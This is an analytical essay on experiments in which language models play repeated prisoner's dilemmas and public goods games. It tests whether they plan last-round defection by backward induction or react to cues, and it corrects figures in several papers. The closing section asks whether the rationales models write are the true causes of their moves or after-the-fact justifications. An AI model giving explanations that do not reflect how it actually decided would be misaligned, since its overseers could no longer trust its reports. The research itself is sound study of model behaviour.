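The four Claude models in the table cooperated 67 to 71 per cent of the time in round two, so plain retaliation would explain almost all of their early fall from 100 per cent. It doesn't explain why Opus 4.6 had dropped to 56 per cent by round nine. The six other games may have lowered the figure, or Opus may have stopped cooperating with some partners early. Either way, the drop came before the last round, and Opus's rate of 57 per cent in round ten is compatible with it cooperating with nearly every partner that was still cooperating.

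The change from round nine to round ten is a better measure of last-round defection, because each model faces the same opponents in both rounds. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of its 72 games in round nine and 41 in round ten. But retaliation can also lower cooperation between those rounds. The imaginary tit-for-tat player drops by 15 points only because it is out of step with two of its opponents, so Opus 4.5's 8-point drop, a net change of six games, means little. Sonnet 4.5's 29-point drop is larger than retaliation would produce in this calculation, so it is probably in part a response to the end. Gemini 3 Pro went from cooperating in 33 of 61 games to cooperating in none. Retaliation can't explain that, because a retaliating player would have kept cooperating with the opponents that never defect first.

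Combining ten games adds further noise. In the harshest version of the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation payoff is 7 points, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round and do better than steady cooperators. In another of the ten games, the El Farol bar, players choose whether to visit a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60 per cent of them go. The better choice depends on what the others do, so there is no defection to predict in the last round. Mixing such games can shift a model's average but is unlikely to make it fall suddenly to exactly zero.

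The trial counts in the paper don't add up. Affonso reports 51,906 trials in total, which matches the list of trials for each model, but puts the two parts of the study at 54,560 and about 3,300, or nearly 58,000 together. For the last-round analysis, Affonso gives a total of 7,668 games but also reports between 7 and 20 games per model, which would make at most 500 for 25 models. The credible figure is 7,668, because the games listed for each model add up to it and the percentages match those counts. For example, 56.9 per cent is 41 out of 72 games, and no whole number of games out of seven gives that percentage.

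The frontier models' rates are each based on 56 to 90 games, which is enough to establish a drop to zero. But one game per opponent is too few to tell how a model usually treats any particular opponent.

### Reciprocity does not predict the last round

Affonso also measured how each model responds to its partner's previous move:

| Model | Cooperates after the partner cooperated | Cooperates after the partner defected | Affonso's label |
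|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Affonso compares the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat and the grudge-holders to grim trigger, but these figures are not enough to distinguish the two strategies. Both defect immediately after a partner's defection, so both would score 0 in the third column. They differ only when a partner has defected and then resumed cooperating, and the second column mixes those cases with rounds in which the partner had never defected.

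A small difference in behaviour can also change a model's label. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated after about 5 of 181 defections and Claude Opus 4.5 after about 7 of 172, but they have different labels. GPT-4.1 meets the stated condition for a grudge-holder, which is cooperating after fewer than 3 per cent of defections, but has the other label.

These averages include round ten, in which Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated, so they understate how reciprocal it was in earlier rounds. Its partners cooperated about two thirds of the time across all rounds. If they did so at the same rate in round nine, then in rounds two to nine Gemini 3 Pro cooperated about 87 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated. For most of the game it played much like Claude Opus 4.6, and its partners could not have predicted its round-ten defection from how it had treated them up to round nine.

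Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after being betrayed. Affonso leaves open whether this comes from the model's training, but it may also come from the set-up. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, which used fixed letters for the two options and a temperature of 0, the model cooperated in every round. Affonso used a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options, and according to one passage in the supplement, the letter for cooperation changed from one round to the next. If that happened during play, a model that repeated letters from the history would often have picked the opposite of its earlier choice.

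### Changes between generations

Overall cooperation in Affonso's data differs greatly between models from the same developer. OpenAI's Mini models became less cooperative with each generation, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Cooperation also fell in the even smaller Nano models, from 15.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 Nano to 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3.

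The 33-fold decline that Affonso reports for OpenAI's models compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class of model. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the defection rate less than doubles, from about 50 to about 94 per cent, so Affonso is wrong to warn that an organisation making this switch would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

Some models in the GPT-5 generation do cooperate. In Pal and colleagues' study, the full-sized GPT-5 cooperated in every round before the last, and in Affonso's own results the later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. Cooperation rose across Google's models, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 35.7 per cent of the time, down from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

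Some of the differences in cooperation between models come from their opponents. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 39 to 40 per cent of the time, and its four frontier models about 70 per cent. Affonso takes this as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku also played against other language models, several of which almost always defect. Haiku 4.5 was responding to a defection in half of its rounds, compared with 28 per cent for Opus 4.6. The opponents don't explain the whole gap, because after a partner cooperated, Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time and Opus 92.8 per cent.

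A model's overall cooperation rate is a poor guide to what it does in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, cooperated 69.0 and 70.9 per cent of the time overall, but in round ten, the last, their rates were 32.2 and 58.9 per cent.

### Was Gemini building a reputation?

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's play as the reputation equilibrium of Kreps and his co-authors. But cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth is also the best plan against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and a player can find it without considering what the partner believes.

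The reputation model assumes a partner whose beliefs can be influenced. Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies in this study, so its games can't have been an equilibrium between two players who reason about each other. Gemini could still have been trying to build a reputation, because its prompt described the opponent as another player and it may not have known that the strategies were fixed.

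The timing doesn't support the reputation model either, which predicts that cooperation between two calculating players will begin to break down some time before the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of games in both round eight and round nine, and in no games in round ten.

Affonso points out that the Gemini 3 models write about "trust" and "reputation" through round nine and about defection in round ten. This fits both explanations, because a player who cooperates only to avoid punishment may well call that maintaining trust. A better test would be to tell the model that its partner is a program that copies its last move. Impressing such a program is pointless, but defecting only in round ten is still the best plan. If Gemini 3 Pro still defected only in round ten, reputation would not be needed to explain its play.

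### The same partner, three different last rounds

Affonso's figures combine cooperative and hostile opponents. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2 October 2026) shows what Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 do in the last round with a partner who has cooperated with them. The models played twenty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma presented as an investment game. Each player earned 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator 2.

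The instructions described the partner as a person from an online pool, but it was one of two programs. The generous program rewarded cooperation and was lenient about defection, while the extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating. Before the game, the model read either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative, that it had shown the partner to be competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. After each round, the model received a picture of the partner's face. The face might, for example, look happy after mutual cooperation, or look happy after the partner exploited the model. Each model played ten games in each of the eighteen combinations of these conditions.

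All three models generally defected in the last round against the extortionate partner. With the generous one they differed completely. The table gives the number of games in which each model cooperated in round twenty, along with the choices of people in an earlier experiment with the same design:

| Partner's reputation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
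| Cooperative | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 56 of 98 |
| Unknown | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 113 |
| Competitive | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 55 of 118 |

People cooperated in 52 per cent of these last rounds, far more than the 10 to 20 per cent that Affonso uses as the human standard. A likely reason is that the generous program had given them little cause to stop cooperating, whereas cooperation between two people often collapses before the last round.

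De Melo and colleagues also asked each model, before every choice, how likely the partner was to cooperate. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's average forecast for the last round was 0.88 when the partner had a cooperative reputation and cooperative expressions. It defected in all ten of those games, so it was exploiting partners it expected to cooperate. GPT-5.2 also defected when its forecast was as low as 0.16, where defecting gives the higher expected payoff.

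Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to cooperate when it forecast a higher chance that its partner would cooperate. With a partner of unknown reputation, it cooperated in all ten games when the partner's face stayed neutral (average forecast 0.97) and in two of ten when the partner's expressions were competitive (average forecast 0.60). A player who only wants points has no reason to do this, because the more likely the partner is to cooperate, the more likely defecting is to earn 7 points.

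These results conflict with Affonso's claim that the Gemini 3 family always defects at the end. The zeros in Affonso's table are for the two Pro models, but Affonso also reports a sharp last-round decline for Gemini 3 Flash. Here, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated with the generous partner in 55 of 90 last rounds, so last-round defection is evidently not a fixed trait of that model. The supposedly human partner, the reputation, the faces or the investment story could each explain the difference.

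Sonnet 4.6 is more consistent, and its cooperation did not drop in round ten in Affonso's data or in round twenty here. The results for the OpenAI models are also fairly consistent across studies. The older GPT-4o cooperated with the generous partner in 252 of 351 last rounds in de Melo and colleagues' study, and it cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' study. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 defected in every last round in which a cooperative partner gave them the chance. The change may have begun before GPT-5, since GPT-4.1's cooperation already drops almost to zero in Affonso's data.

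None of these studies includes a model released since mid-2026, so they are evidence about earlier models only.

### Cooperating to the end: a value or a mistake?

Anthropic's frontier models write about fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round, and Affonso suggests that this is because they treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake. Affonso also concedes that they may not be inclined to apply backward induction. But a player in round ten doesn't need backward induction to see that defecting scores more. A model that still cooperates has either missed this or is basing its choice on something other than its own points.

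In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 play a five-round prisoner's dilemma and explain each choice before making it. The prompt told each copy to act like a human who wants to maximise payoffs, thinks strategically and is either selfish or concerned with fairness. Each of the three pairings played 100 games, and cooperation remained high only when both copies had been told to care about fairness.

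Guo then had GPT-4 classify the explanations. In the first four rounds, almost every explanation for cooperating mentioned building a reputation, and fewer than a fifth mentioned altruism. In the last round, where reputation is worthless, some of the cooperation came from the mistaken idea that defecting might provoke the other player to defect in the same round. This is impossible when both players choose at once, but someone who saw only the moves could have taken the error for altruism.

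A mistake of this kind is a less convincing explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation. In the study by de Melo and colleagues, it passed every test of its understanding of the rules and ran at the high or maximum reasoning setting. It was told that points would become lottery tickets, as they had for the human players. Sonnet 4.6 usually defected in the last round against the extortionate partner, so it wasn't cooperating regardless of its partner's behaviour. Yet it cooperated with the generous partner in all 90 games, where occasional confusion would probably have produced at least a few defections.

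The evidence still doesn't show that the model values cooperation for its own sake. A trained habit of returning cooperation would produce the same 90 choices, whether or not the model had considered that the game was about to end. A mistake is more plausible for the four models that cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' study, because they had to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

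Defection also depends on what the model takes its task to be. Pal and colleagues told their models that their reward was the total number of points, but did not ask them to maximize it. When they added a sentence asking for this in a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which had cooperated before, defected in the opening round every time. Giving up 2 points by cooperating in round ten is a mistake only if the model is trying to maximize its points.

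Experimenters could test the two explanations by telling the model plainly that no round follows and that its choice cannot affect its partner's. A model that had overlooked either fact should then defect, while a model that values cooperation should keep cooperating.

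## Do models reason backwards from the end, or react to the words "last round"?

When Pal and colleagues changed "at least 10 rounds" to "10 rounds", GPT-5 began to defect in round 10. Two explanations fit these moves equally well. GPT-5 may have worked out that its partner could no longer retaliate, or it may have learned from its training text that players defect at the end of a prisoner's dilemma and recognised round 10 of 10 as the end.

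Here, a planner is a player that chooses each move by working out its consequences in the remaining rounds. If the end of the game moves, the round in which it defects should move too, and it should defect only where doing so raises its payoff. A planner that expects its partner to defect in round ten should defect in round nine, and the same reasoning can make the first defection earlier still.

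A model that reacts to a cue has learned to associate certain words or numbers with a way of playing. It might, for example, associate "final round" with defecting and "ongoing" with cooperating. Its play should change only when the prompt names the end or the type of game, even if this loses points.

A model that reasons backwards from the end also responds to the words "last round", because it can use that information to plan. So if a model defects after reading them, it could be planning or just reacting to the phrase. To tell which, an experiment needs a situation in which planning and the familiar association between "last round" and defection lead to different moves.

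### Telling the model how the game ends

Some of these experiments use a public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Players can put tokens into a shared pot, which grows and is then split equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used groups of four, with 20 tokens per player per round. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor loses 0.6 whatever the others do. Yet if all four contribute everything, they each end the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. Players know there are ten rounds, so backward induction predicts that nobody ever contributes.

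Teo ran six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model and compared them with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

Teo then varied how the prompt described the game's length: ten rounds, an 80 per cent chance of another round after each one, or only "a series of rounds". The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens with the 80 per cent chance than with ten rounds. Smaller models gave about the same in both cases.

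An 80 per cent chance of another round gives five rounds on average, so expecting a longer game does not explain why the large model gave more. It could still have been planning ahead. A player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything gets 44 tokens, compared with 32 if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. By the formula for random horizons, full cooperation can last if the chance of another round is at least (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or one half. A planner might therefore cooperate when that chance is 80 per cent and hold back when the end is known.

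But a planner should also give nothing in the last round. When Teo added "This is the final round" to the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature setting. Teo treats the exception as noise and concludes that the model retrieves a level of cooperation associated with the type of game, rather than working one out from its position in the game.

This reading fits the results, but the final-round test is weak. Its prompt described a game of ten rounds, listed the results of two rounds, and then announced the last round. A player could reasonably take the announcement for a mistake. In ordinary play, the prompt listed the earlier rounds without numbering the current one, so the model had to count the lines to know it had reached round ten. Some of the apparent inability to plan may therefore be a failure to notice the last round.

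Another of Teo's games, the "beauty contest", gives separate evidence about step-by-step reasoning. Players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others average 50, the best choice is about 33. If they have worked this out too, it is about 22, and further steps lead to 0. The 32-billion model chose 44.44 at every temperature. That is two thirds of two thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps down from the highest possible number, but its choice was further from 0 than the human average of 36.7. A model that takes so few steps in reasoning about other players in a single round is unlikely to be working backwards through ten rounds.

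Teo suggests that larger models may be capable of backward induction, because Affonso reports that they defect in the last round. This is weak evidence, since last-round defection requires only the first step of backward induction, the one step that doesn't involve predicting what the partner will do.

### The same history with a different future

When models play whole games, changing the horizon also changes the history they respond to. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CoopShift*, avoided this by writing the history themselves. They told each model that it was in round 41 and asked for one move. One prompt said the interaction would end after this round, and the other gave a 99 per cent chance of another round. Both prompts had the same payoffs and record of earlier play.

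The experiment covered seven families of open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, at three stages of training: after pretraining on text (Base), after fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), and after further training on preferences or rewards (Aligned). The 22 versions of the game history ranged from an empty record to forty rounds in which everyone cooperated, nobody cooperated, or the players changed course halfway.

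The table gives results for four of their seven games. In the donation game, a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit each of two others. In the shared-resource game, players choose between low and high extraction, and each unit earns less as total extraction rises. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims an amount of money, and the lower claimant receives a bonus while the higher one pays a penalty, so each player wants to claim slightly less than the other. The table shows average claims for this game, on a scale from 0 to 100, and percentages of cooperative choices for the others.

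| Game | "Final round" | "99% chance of another" | Change, Base | Change, SFT | Change, Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 73.7 | 73.2 | −0.1 | +2.5 | −3.9 |
| Donation | 61.0 | 64.0 | −0.8 | +5.5 | +4.4 |
| Shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 | +6.2 | +14.0 | +25.1 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 53.2 | 40.7 | −8.4 | −11.4 | −17.9 |

The final-round column is the most informative. A planner who wants points never contributes in the last round of a public goods or donation game, but the models did so 74 and 61 per cent of the time, respectively. Hostile or friendly histories can't explain those rates, because no history makes contributing profitable when no round follows.

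The models' response to the promise of more rounds is just as hard to explain by one general method of planning. In the public goods game, that promise raised contributions at the SFT stage and lowered them at the Aligned stage. In the traveler's dilemma, it lowered claims at all three stages, even though a planner has more reason to claim a large amount when the game goes on, because players who will meet again can keep claims high by threatening to undercut each other later. The shared-resource game is the only one with a sizeable change in the direction expected of a planner. The average effect is larger than the spread between model families in that game and the traveler's dilemma, but smaller in the other five games.

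Besides the horizon, the prompt with the 99 per cent chance also differed in saying that later rounds would reveal the player's action and that the goal was to maximise long-run points. An instruction to maximise can change play by itself. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, it made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defect from the first round. It could also be why claims fell in the traveler's dilemma. Because of these differences between the prompts, none of the changes in the table is an effect of the horizon alone.

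Liu and colleagues also tested the models with records from real public goods games in place of the scripted histories. The SFT models contributed 35.8 per cent of the time in a final round and 41.9 per cent when the game would probably continue. For the Aligned models, the rates were 34.6 and 41.4 per cent. With these records, models from both training stages contributed less in a final round, as a planner would, although there were large differences between model families.

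Showing the models the records of earlier rounds had a bigger effect. Compared with hiding the records, it lowered contributions in the declared final round by 15.7 percentage points for the SFT models and 12.0 points for the Aligned models. The partners' past behaviour doesn't change which contribution earns the most in the last round of this game, so at least part of the defection in that round is a reaction to the past. An experimenter could easily mistake it for calculation about the future.

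Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *FAIRGAME*, had four models from before 2025 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages, and either told them the number of rounds or withheld it. They report that knowing the length promoted cooperation, which they attribute to agents being able to "plan strategies with the endgame in mind". Game theory predicts the opposite effect, because a player who plans with the endgame in mind has a reason to defect that is missing when the length is unknown.

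The evidence for the effect is also unclear. According to another sentence in the same passage, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more in English when the number of rounds was unknown. But the caption of the relevant chart describes the two conditions as knowing or not knowing the opponent's personality, rather than the number of rounds. Buscemi and colleagues measured total penalties over ten rounds and give no separate figures for the last round, so even a clear difference would not show in which rounds it arose.

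### When skipping the last round is a mistake

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting in the last round always earns more, so a model that reasons backwards from the end and a model that associates endings with defection both defect. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game in which the two can act differently. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses what they have left with a probability p, which the players know. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round.

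Suppose everyone has given 2 units in each of the first nine rounds. The pool holds 108 units and needs exactly 2 more from each player. A player who expects the other five to give 2 can do the same and keep 20 units for certain, or give nothing and keep 22 with probability 1 − p. Giving is better whenever p is above 1 in 11. At p = 0.9, giving nothing leaves the player with 2.2 units on average instead of 20.

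Qwen3-235B skipped the last round even when this made its group miss the target. In groups made up entirely of copies of this model, nearly every player gave 2 units a round until round ten, when it gave nothing. These groups reached the target in 2 per cent of games, but would have reached it in all of them if each player had repeated its previous move. When a single Qwen3-235B played with five programs that always gave 2 units, it also gave for nine rounds and skipped the tenth, and the group nearly always missed the target by that one contribution. In groups that mixed two models, Qwen3-235B skipped 92 per cent of the time when the pool was one round of equal shares short, compared with 0.1 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

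Qwen3-235B's payments in the first nine rounds are the best evidence that it wasn't looking ahead to the tenth. If the others skip the last round, the target is out of reach and paying is a waste, so skipping is the right reply. But a player who foresaw this would not have put 18 units into a pool that was bound to fail. It would have kept its money from the start, or given 4 units in some earlier round to make up the shortfall.

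Huynh and colleagues also compared last rounds in which the player's contribution was needed with those in which the others' equal shares were already enough. Qwen3-235B skipped its contribution equally often in both. They conclude that its behaviour depends on the round number, not the state of the pool, as the cue account predicts. How often the model skipped its last-round contribution varied widely between prompts, however. When they deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, its average contribution rose from about 18 to 35 units and its groups reached the target.

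The other models' last rounds look more like planning. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped mostly when its contribution was not needed, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped mostly once the pool had reached the target. A player who skips because the others' shares will be enough has to predict that they will contribute, so Luna was predicting its partners' last move, or at least following a rule that gives the same result.

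Better evidence of looking ahead comes from the middle of the game. When a model played beside five programs that never contributed, its efforts were hopeless, and at some point the record proved it. Six players can add at most 24 units a round, or 96 in four rounds. After round six, then, the pool can no longer reach 120 unless the model has already paid in 24 units by itself. When the five programs always gave 4 units, they reached the target without help by round six. The table shows the average number of units each model contributed before and after the outcome was settled:

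| Model | Before, partners never give | Before, partners always give 4 | After, partners never give | After, partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a little over 2 units a round to the hopeless pool for about six rounds, then stopped almost completely at around the point when the pool could no longer be filled. The prompt did not announce that point or show the running total. The natural way to find it is to look ahead and compare the missing amount with what the remaining rounds could supply. The model may instead have given up on stingy partners, but then the timing would be a coincidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less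 before that point, so their stopping could more easily be a response to partners who never contributed.

A model that can do such a calculation may not use it. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models which of two plans earned more on average: paying 2 units every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. The right answer changes when p passes one half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly gave the right answer on both sides of that point, yet contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Four of the five models (all except Luna) also kept contributing when p was zero and there was nothing to protect, which caution would not explain. When the models were told that only their own payoff mattered, Claude's and Gemini's contributions at zero risk fell close to zero, so some of the earlier contributions may have come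 from an unclear goal.

### Does defection spread to earlier rounds?

People who play many ten-round games start to defect earlier as they learn to expect defection at the end. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters do the same. They grouped five copies of the same model and had every pair play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated that the game would last exactly ten rounds. Then they repeated the cycle, giving each copy an anonymous record of its earlier games. For every game, they recorded the round in which each player first defected, using round 11 for players who never defected.

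The test was inconclusive because many models switched back and forth or defected at random early on, rather than cooperating for a while and then stopping. We can therefore infer little about the end of the game from their first defection. Human beginners cause the same problem, and Embrey and colleagues found the gradual unravelling only when they looked at pairs that had got past the first round. The models' games would need similar treatment before anyone could say whether their defections move earlier.

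Some groups also contained "resilient cooperators", copies prompted to forgive defections and not to exploit the final rounds. When two of the five copies had these instructions, the other copies of Qwen3-8B first defected 1.3 rounds later than in groups without resilient cooperators. A planner should wait longer if its partner is less likely to defect at the end, but a model that only retaliated would also defect later, because it would have less to retaliate against. Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, first defected 2.9 rounds earlier.

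Jung and colleagues' records of Qwen3-8B's reasoning suggest that it sometimes defects because it considers only the current round, rather than because it plans ahead or reacts to cues. In a thirty-round game against a programmed opponent, the model called the probability that the opponent would cooperate p, and compared the points it could expect from cooperating and defecting in that round. With the standard payoffs, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more, so the model defected in round 3. In round 14, it estimated p as one half from past moves, and calculated an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

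This calculation is correct in the last round, but in round 3 or round 14 it ignores how the opponent might respond. A model that repeats it in every round will always defect, as backward induction predicts for a game with a known end. The model can therefore play the equilibrium perfectly without ever considering the end. Testing it in a game with a hidden or random end would reveal this, because the one-round calculation would still lead it to defect.

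As a simpler remedy, Jung and colleagues reminded the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. The gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate opponents then grew from 53 to 80 percentage points, and in the group games the model cooperated more and defected later. The reminder added no information about payoffs, partners or the number of rounds. A player who had already thought through the remaining rounds would have had no reason to change, so much of the model's defection without the reminder probably came from considering one round at a time.

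### When the players don't know the end

Cooperation in late rounds is evidence against backward induction only if the players know the game is near its end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment first published in March 2026, every game lasted fifteen rounds. The original paper described the length as random, with an upper limit that the players knew, and compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a known end. But the prompt gave the current round number and no information about the length. A corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), withdraws the comparison. When the end is hidden, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the players think more rounds are likely enough, so the models' failure to defect in round fifteen is not evidence about whether they can plan.

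The original data also contained a late fall in cooperation that came from recording empty answers as defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had limited each answer to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), including the model's hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking often reached the limit before giving an answer, and 1,498 of its 1,920 moves were recorded as defections for this reason. In the recorded data, cooperation among all seven models fell to 76 per cent. Without the empty answers, it was 94.5 per cent in the first two rounds and 89.5 per cent in rounds eleven to fifteen.

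Anyone who saw only the recorded moves might have taken this for unravelling, or for a sign that models which reason at length become more ruthless. The error is most likely with the models one would expect to plan, because they write the most before they answer. A study that reports a decline near the end should therefore also report how many answers in each round were empty or cut short.

### What would count as planning

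None of these experiments shows a model defecting before the last round because it foresaw the opponent's last-round defection, even among the models that defect most cleanly at the end. When two copies of GPT-5 played each other in Pal and colleagues' study, both waited until round ten to defect, although either would have earned more by defecting in round nine. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation in Affonso's study also didn't drop just before round ten. Both models may still be able to look two rounds ahead, because waiting is reasonable for a planner who thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the partner is playing tit-for-tat.

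An experimenter could find out by keeping the number of rounds fixed and changing what the model knows about its partner. Suppose the prompt describes the partner as a program that cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move, with one possible exception at the end. With the standard payoffs, a model that cooperates up to its first defection and defects from then on would earn these totals over ten rounds:

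| Partner's rule | First defection in round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the previous move throughout | 28 | 30 | **32** |
| Same, but always defects in round 10 | 28 | **30** | 28 |
| Same, but always defects in rounds 9 and 10 | **28** | 26 | 25 |

The partner follows a different rule in each of the three cases. A model that plans ahead should first defect in round ten in the first case, round nine in the second and round eight in the third. A model that reacts to the words "round 10 of 10" should first defect in round ten in all three, and one that considers each round separately should defect from the start.

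This would show that a model can use a prediction about the partner's last move, but not that it can make one, because the prompt supplies it. To test that, the experimenter could tell the model only that the partner also knows the game's length and wants as many points as possible. Before each move, the experimenter would ask how likely the partner is to defect in the final round, as de Melo and colleagues did for the current round. Early defection would be good evidence of foresight if the model also gave a high probability of final-round defection, and if the early defection shifted with the stated end and disappeared when the prompt hid the length.

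A false ending would directly test whether models react to the words "last round". The prompt could call round ten "the last round" of a first half and add that ten more rounds with the same partner will follow. If the partner copies the previous move, defecting in round ten would lose the model points in round eleven. A model that plans ahead should therefore keep cooperating, so one that defects in round ten is responding to the words.

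## Do the reasons that models write show that a betrayal was planned?

Suppose that in round ten of ten a model writes that its partner can no longer retaliate, and then defects. The remark gives a reason to defect, but it doesn't prove that the model defected for that reason. The remark may have caused the defection, in which case the model would have cooperated without it. It may only have accompanied the defection, if the words "round 10 of 10" trigger both the remark and a habit of defecting. Or the model may have already decided to defect and written the remark to justify it.

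An explanation can cause a move only if the model writes it before the move, because a language model writes a small piece of text at a time and each piece depends on everything before it. But the model may already lean strongly towards one move before it starts writing, and that leaning can shape the explanation. To test whether the explanation affects the move, an experimenter has to interfere with the explanation and see whether the move changes. One way is to cut the explanation off partway and ask for the move there, as Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube do.

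### Nearly 32,000 explanations

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) collected 31,949 short rationales that models wrote, one before each move, in seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments. Models from OpenAI, Google and, in the last tournament, Anthropic played each other and programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Each tournament had five phases, and after each phase strategies gained or lost copies depending on their scores.

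The prompt told the model to maximise its total score and stated the chance that the match would end after each round. This chance was 10 per cent in four tournaments, 25 per cent in two and 75 per cent in one. Matches also stopped at thirty rounds, but the prompt, as Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it, did not mention this limit. The models therefore never knew that a round was the last, so their rationales can show whether they took the stated chance of ending into account, but not whether they planned to betray a partner in a known last round.

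When the game has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, the chance of another round is above one half, so a calculating player should cooperate with a grim-trigger partner. At 75 per cent, the player should defect, because always defecting earns 5.33 points on average and always cooperating earns 4. The table shows how often the newer models cooperated and how often each company's rationales mentioned the horizon. In the first two rows, the last two columns also include older models.

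| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Google rationales that mention the horizon | OpenAI rationales that mention the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | 55.0% | 42.6% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | 98.6% | 30.0% (3 of 10) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 77 to 2 per cent when the stated horizon became short. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever, and its last copies disappeared after two phases. Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed during it, but such a large fall in Gemini's cooperation is hard to explain without the stated horizon. This evidence comes from the models' moves, however, and doesn't depend on the reasons they wrote.

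Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku played only in the last tournament, where the chance of ending was 10 per cent. It was the most forgiving of the three models. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated in the next round 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.3 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 9.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all small models from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may not hold for the companies' later models.

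### Mentioning the horizon and using it

Payne and Alloui-Cros used two language models as coders to label a random tenth of the rationales. One coder labelled 78 per cent of the sample as mentioning the horizon, and the other labelled 76 per cent. For reasoning about the opponent, the figures were 73 and 86 per cent. These differed because one coder counted only guesses about the opponent's type, such as "they seem to be playing tit-for-tat", while the other also counted any reaction to the opponent's past moves.

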